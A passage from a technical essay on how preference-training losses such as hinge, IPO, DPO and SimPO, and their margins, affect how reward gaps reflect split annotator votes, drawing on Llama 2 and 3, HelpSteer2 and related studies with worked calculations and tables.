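The size of the majority doesn't change this result. With a vote of 51 to 49 the slope is only −0.02, but the loss is still smallest at a gap of δ, as it is with a vote of 99 to 1. Only an exact tie is different, because the slope is then zero between −δ and δ and every gap in that range is equally good. Training with the hinge loss, unlike training with the logistic margin, therefore preserves which side won but erases the vote share, and no correction can recover it.

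Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, which corresponds to an implied share of 0.73. In the variant they favour, the starting model writes eight summaries of each text, and a ranking model trained on human comparisons picks the winners in place of human voters. The ranking model matched the human choice in 73% of held-out comparisons, so some of its choices must be close calls or wrong, yet the loss requires the full margin for every one. Even so, when crowdworkers compared four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the one from SLiC-HF 73% of the time and the one from the starting model 5% of the time. A loss can treat narrow and wide majorities alike and still improve the average summary, because most of the improvement depends on which summary is preferred, not on how many people prefer it.

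### The squared loss follows the size of the lead

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose a method called Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO. Its loss for one recorded choice is, up to a constant factor,

(h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is DPO's gap without the factor β, and τ sets how strongly the method holds the policy to the reference model. With all the votes, the average is

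p (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) (h + 1/(2τ))²

and setting its slope to zero gives

h = (2p − 1) / (2τ)

The gap is proportional to the majority's lead, which is 0.2 for six to four, and never exceeds the target 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.25 the target is 2 and the six-to-four gap is 0.40, almost exactly the calibrated value, because the calibrated gap is close to 2(2p − 1) for any narrow majority. Lopsided votes get less than their calibrated gap at this τ. Changing τ scales all gaps by the same factor. The next table compares the losses on votes from a tie to unanimity.

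| Vote | Logistic, no margin | Logistic, γ = 1 | Hinge, δ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 51–49 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 100–0 | no finite value | no finite value | 1 or more | 2 |

IPO's target differs from a margin because its squared loss penalizes gaps above the target as well as below it. The logistic loss with γ keeps falling even after the gap passes γ.

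That restraint has odd consequences when answers appear in several pairs. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider three answers, of which the second beats the first and the third beats the second. IPO places the third answer two full targets above the first. If the dataset also records that the third beats the first, this distance shrinks to four thirds of a target, despite the added evidence that the third is better, because IPO also pulls the gap in the new pair toward a single target. Azar and colleagues show that, in general, IPO's optimal gap reflects how often each answer wins against all the alternatives in the data. The formula (2p − 1)/(2τ) holds for a pair whose answers appear nowhere else.

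### When only one label is left

Most datasets contain only one annotator's label or the majority label for each pair, not ten votes. In either case, the loss treats p as 1, regardless of how people's preferences are split.

For the logistic loss, this removes the downward push from the dissenting votes and leaves only the upward push σ(−h). That push is positive at every gap, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. The same is true with a margin, since σ(γ − h) is also always positive. Under IPO, the gap rises to the full target of 1/(2τ), five times what it would be for a six-to-four vote. The hinge loss is minimized by any gap of at least δ.

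A margin of 1 raises the optimal logistic gap from 0.41 to 0.73, while discarding the four dissenting votes raises it to infinity. Judged by the optimum alone, reducing the votes to one label does far more damage than adding the margin. After that reduction, the optimal gap is infinite with or without a margin.

Azar and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on this problem. They show that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and classical RLHF both maximize the average log-odds of winning, log(p / (1 − p)), minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Log-odds grow steeply near unanimity. A rise from 98% to 99% adds as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50% to 67%, although only one annotator in a hundred changes their mind. At 100% the log-odds are infinite and no finite penalty can outweigh them, so the best policy never produces the losing answer, however large β is.

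A true vote of 100% may be rare, but a small sample produces one easily. Azar and colleagues give the example of an answer that 80% of people prefer. With a single label, it looks unanimous four times out of five. With three labels, all three favour it about half the time. (In the first case, the remaining fifth of the pairs look unanimous in the wrong direction.)

They argue that classical RLHF suffers less because its reward model fits the labels imperfectly. With labels of 0 and 1, the ideal scores would be infinite, but in practice regularization keeps them finite, so the penalty for straying from the reference model can still balance the reward. DPO loses this accidental protection because it skips the reward model.

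Azar and colleagues tested the argument on problems small enough to solve on an ordinary computer. In one, the policy chooses among three answers, and the dataset contains one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top answer at every regularization strength they tried, in all ten repetitions. IPO stayed close to the reference model when the regularization was strong. For two answers with a unanimous preference and a reference model that gives them equal probability, IPO's formula gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, whereas DPO gives it 1 in both cases. Azar and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't measure how large the problem is in practice.

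Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that if no answer appears in more than one pair and every answer has its own parameter, DPO's gap grows without limit for any β above zero. Changing β affects how fast the gap grows but not where the policy ends up. They also point out that the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. It can reach its minimum when the rejected answers have probability zero and the chosen ones have very little, with nearly all the probability on texts that nobody rated.

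Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) are less worried about this in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. They treat DPO, SLiC and IPO as one method with three interchangeable losses, and they agree that the logistic loss drives the gap towards infinity when the labels separate the answers perfectly. But they argue that preferences are almost never deterministic in practice, so the logistic loss behaves reasonably well. In their summarization experiments, the losses reached similar win rates once each had a suitable β.

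Both points are fair but address a different question. Even if people are split on a pair, a dataset with one label per pair makes their preference look deterministic. And win rates measure which answers a policy tends to write, not how its gap on a six-to-four pair compares with its gap on a unanimous one. Tang and colleagues note that convex losses of this kind all put the same answer ahead if they slope downwards at zero, though the size of the lead can differ drastically. The logistic loss with a margin also meets that condition, so adding a margin never puts the minority's answer ahead. The reputations of the two methods have hardly changed since. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists DPO as "overfit-prone" and IPO as the regularized alternative.

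### What a margin adds before training stops

Developers stop training while the gap is still finite. With one label per pair, the final gap depends on how strongly the loss is still widening it when training stops, so the margin matters again.

For one recorded choice, the loss pushes up the chosen answer's lead h with strength σ(γ − h), where γ is the margin. When h is already 1, more than twice the lead that matches a six-to-four vote, the push is 0.27 without a margin and 0.50 with γ = 1. Without a margin, a push of 0.50 occurs only when the chosen answer has no lead.

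Kruzhilov offers a simple model of where this ends. Training on a pair effectively stops once the slope of the loss, measured against the log-probabilities, falls below some tolerance s. The tolerance stands for everything that ends training in practice, such as a shrinking learning rate, random noise and a limited number of steps. For DPO the slope is β σ(−h), and setting it equal to s gives

h = log(β/s − 1)

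The formula applies when β is more than twice s; below that, training never gets going. Kruzhilov's fit to actual training runs puts s at about 0.0006. With β = 0.01, the gap then ends at about 2.75, an implied share of 0.94 from a single label. Kruzhilov's model covers DPO without a margin, but the same step works with one. Setting β σ(γ − h) equal to s gives

h = γ + log(β/s − 1)

When the dissenting votes are dropped, the margin adds its full amount to the final gap. With γ = 1, the gap rises from 2.75 to 3.75 and the implied share from 0.94 to 0.98. The gap grows by the same amount on every pair, whether people were divided or unanimous. With all ten votes, a margin of 1 added only 0.33 to the six-to-four gap, because it also strengthened the opposing effect of the four dissenting votes. Dropping those votes therefore widens the gap directly and also makes the margin's effect larger.

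Stopping training earlier reduces the excess, and Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard precaution, but it applies to all pairs at once. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified language model that ignores word order and find that the probability of the chosen answer collapses fastest when the two answers are similar. Stopping early enough for those pairs leaves the others undertrained.

### Similar pairs share parameters

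The other assumption, that training can set each gap separately, is also too strong. A language model computes every gap with the same weights, so it gives similar pairs similar gaps.

Suppose the data contain ten different questions like the one about the necklace, each with a long and a short answer. One annotator judges each pair, and six of the ten choose the long answer. If the model can't distinguish the pairs in any relevant way, it must give all ten the same gap, so the ten single-label losses add up to exactly the loss for one pair with ten votes. The optimum returns to 0.41, or to 0.73 with a margin of 1. This averaging explains how Anthropic's early reward models could be well calibrated without several votes on each pair. It also means that a margin distorts the optimum in exactly the cases where single labels would otherwise give the right answer.

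Majority labels don't average out in the same way. Suppose 60% of people prefer the long answer and a random panel of five judges each pair. The panel's majority favours the long answer 68% of the time, so a model trained on the majority labels learns a gap of 0.77 even without a margin. Training on individual votes with a margin of 1 gives a gap of 0.73, so for this split, a five-person majority vote exaggerates the preference about as much as a margin of 1 does. Combining majority labels with a margin of 1 exaggerates it further, giving a gap of 1.31 and an implied share of 0.79. As panels get larger, the majority becomes more certain to favour the long answer, and the gap grows without limit.

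This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues' reward models were more confident when trained on majority labels than when trained on all votes.

A large model can tell many pairs apart and partly memorize them, especially if it sees the data more than once. Its gap on a given pair should therefore lie between the averaged value and the runaway one. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves that a policy can still generalize from partly mislabelled comparisons, provided training time is limited and the share of wrong labels stays sufficiently below one half. But the minority's labels on a contested pair aren't wrong, and a guarantee that tolerates them as noise doesn't ensure that the model preserves them.

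Sharing can also do harm of its own. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so it can't represent every set of rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO, given unlimited votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model, picks the representable rewards whose predicted vote shares come closest to the true shares, weighting each pair by how often people compared it.

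Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number. Increasing it raises the first answer's implicit reward, lowers the second's by the same amount, and leaves the third's unchanged. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO sets the number so that the first answer's reward exceeds the third's by about 1, the correct amount. This gives the second answer, which people like best, the lowest implicit reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of people prefer the second answer to the first, but the learned rewards imply 12%.

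The proof uses a large β to keep the policy near the reference model, and its model has one parameter, while a real model has billions. But the example doesn't require a margin, majority labels or a shortage of votes. So even under ideal conditions, a gap of 0.41 only minimizes the plain logistic loss on this one pair. A model that must fit thousands of other pairs with the same weights may settle on a gap well above or below that.

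## Llama 2: margins scaled to how strongly an annotator preferred an answer

The calculations so far used the same margin for every vote. Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, used a margin scaled to how strongly the annotator preferred an answer. The models are now outdated, but *Llama 2* remains useful because it compares reward models trained with and without this margin on the same test data.

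### A small gain in accuracy and a wider spread of scores

Meta tried two sets of margins for its four ratings, which ran from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" (or unsure). The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. In both sets, a pair the annotator found nearly equal keeps the plain logistic loss.

The published comparison covers the reward model for helpfulness (Meta trained a separate one for safety). The table gives the percentage of held-out answer pairs in which the model scored the annotator's choice higher.

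| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain is half a point at most. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so each average has a sampling error of at least 0.4 points. All three models were tested on the same pairs, which makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable than that, but the difference between 63.0 and 62.9 is too small to be meaningful. The clearest improvement is on the "significantly better" pairs, where Meta considered accuracy most important for improving the chat model. On the least distinct pairs, the large margin did slightly worse than the small one, even though both schedules give these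 pairs a margin of zero. If the drop is real, it must come from the larger margins on other pairs, since all pairs are used to train the same weights.

The margin also pushed the reward scores towards the extremes, forming two clusters, and the large margin did this more strongly. Meta concluded that reward calibration deserved further work, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. However, some of the clustering may be an effect of the scale. The paper reports other reward scores on a scale from 0 to 1, after applying the logistic function. On that scale, a single bell curve of raw scores centred on zero turns into two clusters once its standard deviation exceeds about 1.4. If the plot of the clusters uses the same scale, it shows that the margin spread the scores out, but not that answers of middling quality disappeared.

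Meta also reports that its reward models were "well calibrated" overall. Three annotators rated the quality of each answer in a test set from 1 to 7, and the average reward score rose with the rating. This is compatible with the clustering of scores, because if better answers land in the upper cluster more often, the average climbs smoothly even though few individual scores lie in the middle. But Meta did not compare reward gaps with vote shares, so the result doesn't show whether a pair that split annotators six to four got a reward gap that implies the same split.

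Much of the extra spread in the scores probably didn't affect the chat model. In the first rounds of tuning, Meta used the reward model only to pick the best of several sampled answers, so the size of the gaps between scores didn't matter. When Meta later added reinforcement learning, it first rescaled the scores to a standard mean and spread. Rescaling cancels any uniform stretching but not changes in the gaps' relative widths, so pairs with strong preferences could still end up with disproportionately wide gaps.

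### A strong preference is not a shared one

The rating records how strongly one person feels, not how many people agree. One annotator may find the short answer about necklaces significantly better, and another the long one. The pair would get the largest margin whichever of them Meta asked. A graded margin therefore protects pairs that feel close to one rater, but it pushes hardest where feelings are strong, even when raters feel strongly in opposite directions. Annotators had strong, opposite preferences on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

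Meta's procedure hid disagreement about what a prompt meant, because the annotator who chose between the answers had also written the prompt. An annotator who typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" would have had one reading in mind, and the data would not have reflected the other reading.

For pairs with several votes, the effect of a graded margin follows from the earlier calculation. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A and gets the margin a, while the rest prefer B and get the margin b. The loss is lowest where

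p σ(a − h) = (1 − p) σ(b + h)

Substituting h = (a − b)/2 + k turns this into the earlier equation for k, with a uniform margin of (a + b)/2. The gap h is therefore half the difference between the two margins, plus the gap that a uniform margin equal to their average would produce. The table shows the result for a six-to-four vote under Meta's large schedule.

| Six annotators find A | Four annotators find B | Reward gap | Implied share for A |
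|---|---|---|---|
| negligibly better | negligibly better | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| slightly better | slightly better | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| significantly better | significantly better | 2.32 | 0.91 |
| significantly better | slightly better | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| slightly better | significantly better | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| negligibly better | significantly better | −0.48 | 0.38 |

In the last row the minority's answer comes out ahead, which can't happen with a uniform margin. Some would welcome this, since the four people in the minority care a great deal and the other six hardly care at all. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) supports this view by arguing that the share of people who choose an answer doesn't show how much better it is. Everyone may prefer an answer with a typo fixed, and everyone may prefer one with a dangerous dose of medicine removed, but the second improvement matters far more. A strength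 rating can record that difference.

That argument doesn't justify the gap of 2.32 that the margin produces in the third row. Both sides in that row feel equally strongly, so weighting people by intensity still leaves a 60% majority and a gap of 0.41.

In its defence, strength and agreement tend to go together. Meta's annotators agreed with each other more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones. Strong preferences are also more stable within one person, which is why *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on the "much better" comparisons. *ResponseRank* uses agreement between annotators as a stand-in for strength in its language experiments. The necklace pair would count as weak under that measure but strong under Meta's rating. The correlation helps on average, but it fails on pairs where people hold strong opposing views.

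*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method from an earlier Apple report, which turned ratings of preference strength into soft labels, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. Training then treats one person's strongest preference as though 95 out of 100 people shared it. Apple's own graders, however, differed on about 20–30% of the preference data, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

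Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose soft labels such as Meta's margins by intuition, without modeling how people arrive at a rating. In their alternative, each rating corresponds to a range of values, and the reward gap plus some random variation determines which range applies. The thresholds between ranges are learned from the data. The model predicts the rating to within one level about 85% of the time. This method avoids arbitrary margins, but it still assigns each pair of answers a single reward gap, which can't show whether annotators were indifferent or strongly divided.

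### Meta drops the margin and keeps the ratings

A year later, Meta dropped the margin from the Llama 3 reward model because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no figures, but Meta's earlier data suggest a possible reason. As the Llama 2 models improved, the share of "negligibly better" pairs, which have no margin, rose sharply from batch to batch. More data also lets a reward model learn from the choices alone which differences people care about, because similar pairs recur and their labels average out.

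Llama 3 dropped the margin, but preference strength still affected its training. Annotators still rated their preferences on four levels, and Meta trained only on pairs with one of the top two ratings. This filter removes pairs that one rater found close, but it keeps pairs on which several raters would strongly disagree. The plain loss treats one answer in each of those pairs as the winner, and it keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, however wide the gap already is. Dropping the margin therefore gives no reason to think that Llama 3 preserved more disagreement than Llama 2.

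The size of the gap between scores also mattered less in Llama 3. Its reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers and helped to filter data, while the policy learned directly from the human comparisons through DPO.

According to Lambert, the most common practice elsewhere is to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer. In 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still lists a margin as a common extension of the reward-model loss, but that margin is fixed.

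### Strength inside or outside the logistic function

The most direct test of Meta's loss by another company comes from NVIDIA. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published new comparisons for the HelpSteer2 pairs, with three levels of strength in each direction and no option for a tie. They compared the plain loss with two others. One subtracts a margin m of 1, 2 or 3 inside the logistic function, as Meta did. The other, the scaled loss, multiplies the plain loss by the same number:

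scaled loss = −m log σ(h)

Scaling the loss this way resembles showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once. If ten annotators all feel equally strongly, m cancels out and a six-to-four vote keeps its gap of 0.41. If the six prefer their answer slightly and the four prefer theirs strongly, the weights are 6 and 12, and the minority's answer leads by 0.69. The scaled loss therefore accounts for intensity without widening the gap when both sides feel equally strongly. For a pair with a single label, it still has no finite optimum, but it widens the gap less than a margin does before training stops. Under Kruzhilov's stopping rule, a weight of 3 adds about 1.1 to the final gap, while a margin of 3 adds 3.

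Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score. Some started from an ordinary chat model and others from a regression model that already predicted helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | From the chat model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
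| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin brought no overall gain when training started from the chat model. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points on safety tasks but fell by 3.1 on reasoning. When training started from the regression model, the result with the margin only matched the 93.0 that the model had scored before the extra training. Wang and colleagues also used the same three losses to train policies with DPO, and the results were too close to tell apart. On Arena-Hard, for instance, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of nearly three points either way.

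These results can't show how either loss handles contested pairs, because the data contained hardly any. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair. They dropped 10% of pairs because the three ratings were too far apart and 22% because the average rounded to zero. Since the form had no tie option, these two rules together removed every pair where the three ratings disagreed about which answer was better. Agreement, measured by quadratic kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Even on the remaining pairs, where people already agreed on the strength of the preference, the margin was the less effective way to use that strength.

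*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested more losses on a 27-billion-parameter model. The plain loss scored highest on RewardBench, at 93.8. A loss that explicitly penalizes predictions close to a tie scored 93.4, the hinge loss 93.3, and a squared loss that pulls the gap towards a fixed margin 92.3. With fewer than 3,000 test items, the sampling error is about half a point, so of these only the squared loss looks clearly worse. None of the losses scaled the margin to preference strength, so the experiment is weak evidence against Meta's version in particular. The data were also unusually clear-cut, because nearly three quarters of the pairs came from collections in which another reward model scored five answers and the highest-scoring one was paired with the lowest.

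### Margins without strength ratings

Rating preference strength takes annotators extra effort, so other researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first had GPT-4 rate Anthropic's comparisons on a four-level scale like Meta's. Margins based on these ratings raised test accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%, a gain about as small as Meta's.

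Qin and colleagues' second method drops the ratings. It computes the average reward gap in each training batch and uses it as the margin for every pair whose own gap is smaller. If the average is 2, a pair with a gap of 0.3 gets a margin of 2, and a pair with a gap of 2.5 gets none. This reverses Meta's schedule, because training now pushes hardest on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps. Qin and colleagues treat gaps near zero as a lack of confidence that training should correct, but a gap near zero may be right for a contested pair.

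*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) shares that aim. Soft labels did not help its reward model tell similar answers apart, but an adaptive margin helped slightly, so the researchers applied the margin to all their data.

Two annotators who agree on the better answer may still rate the strength of their preference differently because they read the scale differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) returns to human judgments of strength, but proposes showing an annotator two preference pairs and asking which preference is stronger. If the annotator says that the preference for correct over incorrect tax advice is stronger than the preference for one necklace answer over the other, and the necklace pair currently has a gap of 0.8, the tax pair gets a margin of 0.8. The necklace pair is used only to set that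 margin, and this comparison does not push its own gap up or down. To keep training stable, the method limits margins to between 0 and 10 and computes them from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

Chittepu and colleagues simulated all the annotators in their experiments, using scores that language models had given to the answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They left out comparisons in which the two preferences were almost equally strong. They also tried two ways of choosing what to compare. One made every preference the stronger member of a comparison equally often. The other drew comparisons at random, so weak preferences were seldom the stronger member.

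On a three-billion-parameter model, equal turns raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 0.71 under plain DPO to 0.79, mainly by improving accuracy on weak preferences. Random comparisons left accuracy at 0.71 but had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, at 14.7%, compared with 12.7% for plain DPO and 11.0% for equal turns. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that equal turns made the model overfit to noisy weak preferences. If so, a developer loses little by training less strongly on those preferences.

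Comparing preferences removes the rating scale, but each comparison still comes from one person. Someone who strongly prefers the short necklace answer and someone who strongly prefers the long one would both rank that pair above a pair of paraphrases, so it would again receive a large margin in favor of whichever answer was labeled as better.

The same experiments also tested DPO with a fixed margin of 1 for every pair. Its accuracy was 0.71, and the correlation between its reward gaps and the differences in UltraFeedback scores was 0.302, both the same as without a margin. This fits the calculation for single labels, in which a uniform margin widens every gap by the same amount.

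## SimPO: the same margin for every pair

Meta's margin requires a strength rating for every comparison. SimPO, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Virginia introduced in 2024, needs no ratings because it applies the same margin to every pair. Newer methods have since outperformed it on benchmarks, but it remains the usual example of a fixed margin, and the SimPO paper tests the effect of increasing that margin.

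### A reward based on average token probability

SimPO drops DPO's reference model. The implicit reward of an answer is β times the average log-probability of its tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. With y_w for the chosen answer, y_l for the rejected one and |y| for an answer's length in tokens, the loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ )

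Meng and colleagues chose this reward because a finished model writes text according to its own probabilities, without a reference model. DPO's implicit reward can rank answers differently from those probabilities. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the chosen answer had the lower average log-probability. SimPO divides by length because long answers have lower total log-probabilities, so training on totals would inflate the probability of long text. Without the division, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

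The recommended settings are a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, though two of the four original runs used a γ outside that range. The reward gap equals γ when the chosen answer's tokens are, on average, e^(γ/β) times as probable as the rejected answer's. The table gives this ratio for the four original runs and for a later run with different settings. The last column applies the earlier split-vote formula to a six-to-four vote, as if training had used all ten votes.

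| Starting model | β | γ | Token ratio | Implied share for a 6–4 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, later run | 10 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.91 |

The later run requires only a modest difference between tokens, but it would exaggerate a narrow majority the most. *AlphaPO* (2025) points out that a larger β brings this loss closer to the hinge loss, which gives every majority the same gap. With γ = 3, a nine-to-one vote gets 2.2 times the gap of a six-to-four vote, compared with 5.4 times without a margin.

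### What happened as the margin grew

To test the margin, Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base, a seven-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback with different values of γ. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own.

As γ increased, accuracy rose, while the win rate rose at first and then fell. The reward gaps spread over a wider range, and the chosen answers became less likely on average, even as their lead over the rejected answers grew. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping the probabilities of texts well calibrated, and leave the question to future work.

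Ranking accuracy can't show whether disagreement has been lost, because it measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose 60% of people prefer the long answer in each of 100 pairs, and one person labels each pair. A model that always favours the long answer matches about 60 of the labels, whether its score gaps imply that 60% or 99% of people prefer that answer. The plain logistic loss on the same labels would be about 0.67 in the first case and 1.85 in the second. So the gaps could fit human votes better, worse or equally well despite the rise in accuracy.

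The fall in the win rate is more informative because it shows that too large a margin can make a model's writing worse. But it doesn't show that contested pairs caused the decline. Language models produced the UltraFeedback scores, so nobody knows which of these pairs people would have disagreed about.

### How much of SimPO's success the margin explains

SimPO did well on the benchmarks of its time. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, including runs with a margin of zero where Meng and colleagues tried them.

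| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO, γ = 0 | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | not tested | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | not tested | 44.7 |

In the first row, the margin accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO. In the second, it adds only 1.2 points, about as much as the standard deviation of a single win rate. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, SimPO training moved Google's Gemma-2-9B-it from 36th to 25th place, which made it the highest-ranked model with fewer than ten billion parameters in September 2024. Nobody entered a version without the margin, so this result doesn't show how much the margin contributed. Still, developers who wanted better answers on average had good reason to try a margin.

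Other results are less favourable. When Meng and colleagues added a margin to DPO, the win rate hardly changed on Mistral-Base (from 15.1 to 15.2) and fell from 26.8 to 23.0 on Mistral-Instruct. They attribute this to a margin that DPO already contains. When DPO computes the gap between two answers, it subtracts the reference model's preference between them, which differs from pair to pair. *Dr. SoW* (2024) found that the ratio of γ to β had little effect on the final model, so it fixed the ratio at 0.3.

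*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares SimPO and DPO on an eight-billion-parameter model and a different dataset. SimPO raised the average score on eleven benchmarks by 5.2 points but finished a point behind DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 28.4 against DPO's 36.1, the reverse of the original ranking. SimPO's advantage therefore depends on the model and the data.

SimPO training can lower a model's accuracy on mathematics problems, a well-known drawback that has little to do with the margin. One version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 78.5% to 57.4% on grade-school problems after SimPO training. Training at a lower learning rate kept the score at 77.9%, but also lowered the model's win rate in chat.

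### Best against worst

For the two Instruct models, Meng and colleagues built their own preference pairs. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a ranking model scored them without any human votes. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) observes that in such data the answer with the higher score always wins, whereas real people would sometimes pick the other.

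This procedure removes most near-ties before training begins. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, two random answers lie within half a standard deviation of each other 28% of the time, but the best and worst of five lie that close only 0.3% of the time. Some near-ties remain because all the answers to certain prompts score almost alike. *BEACON* (2025) pairs the best and worst of 16 answers and discards a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical.

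A wide gap in scores doesn't mean that people agree. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored responses at least as far apart on pairs where annotators strongly disagreed as on other pairs. Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest can therefore remove near-ties but keep the pairs people disagree about. If the ranking model scores longer answers higher, this method will pair the longest answer about the necklaces with the shortest, and people are split between those two.

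The practice is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which an AI judge scores four answers per prompt from 1 to 10. To keep length from deciding the outcome, the model's developers also excluded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A similar filter would have excluded the necklace pair, although the filter has nothing to do with disagreement.

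Benchmarks give developers a reason to prefer clear-cut pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt, picked answers at seven points of the score distribution, and trained a separate DPO policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best pairing reached a win rate of 48.18%, with chosen answers two standard deviations above the mean and rejected answers two below. The win rate was 34.63% when the rejected answer was only one standard deviation below the chosen one. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave a win rate about three points below the best pairing's, despite the lowest training loss, which suggests overfitting. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for image generators, where training worked best on the pairs with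 the largest score differences and worst on those with the smallest.

Both studies used DPO without an added margin. Choosing pairs that are far apart therefore has some of the same effect as adding a margin to the loss. Leaving out a real near-tie is gentler than training on it with a margin, because the policy then gets no direct push towards either answer.

### Filters that mistake disagreement for a lesson

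Some researchers select pairs by the policy's own reward gap instead. Huang and colleagues point out that the two usual rules conflict, since one favours a large gap in the reward model's scores and the other a small gap in the policy's. They combine them into

|reward model's gap| − |policy's gap|

and keep the pairs with the highest values. On SimPO's datasets, training on the top 40% beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) likewise reports that choosing the pairs a policy finds difficult works better than an earlier margin-based rule.

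The absolute values guard against some errors. In one SimPO pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favored the correct one by 5.5. The formula gives this pair a value of only 0.7, compared with a dataset average of about 1.3. But the absolute values don't help when the policy is undecided. If the reward model scores the long necklace answer much higher and the policy gives both answers about the same likelihood, the pair gets a high value. This treats the policy as having something left to learn, when it may already be right.

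Filtering by agreement with a reward model can do more harm. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, the reward model scores the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one, and it filters those pairs out. This makes sense when the label is factually wrong. But if the reward model always scored the long answer higher in the earlier example of ten similar necklace pairs, the filter would delete the four dissenting labels and leave six that all favour the long answer.

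*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also warns against selecting only for clear preferences, but its reason is that DPO can't directly learn to write excellent answers that are missing from the data.

### Over-optimization, with and without a margin

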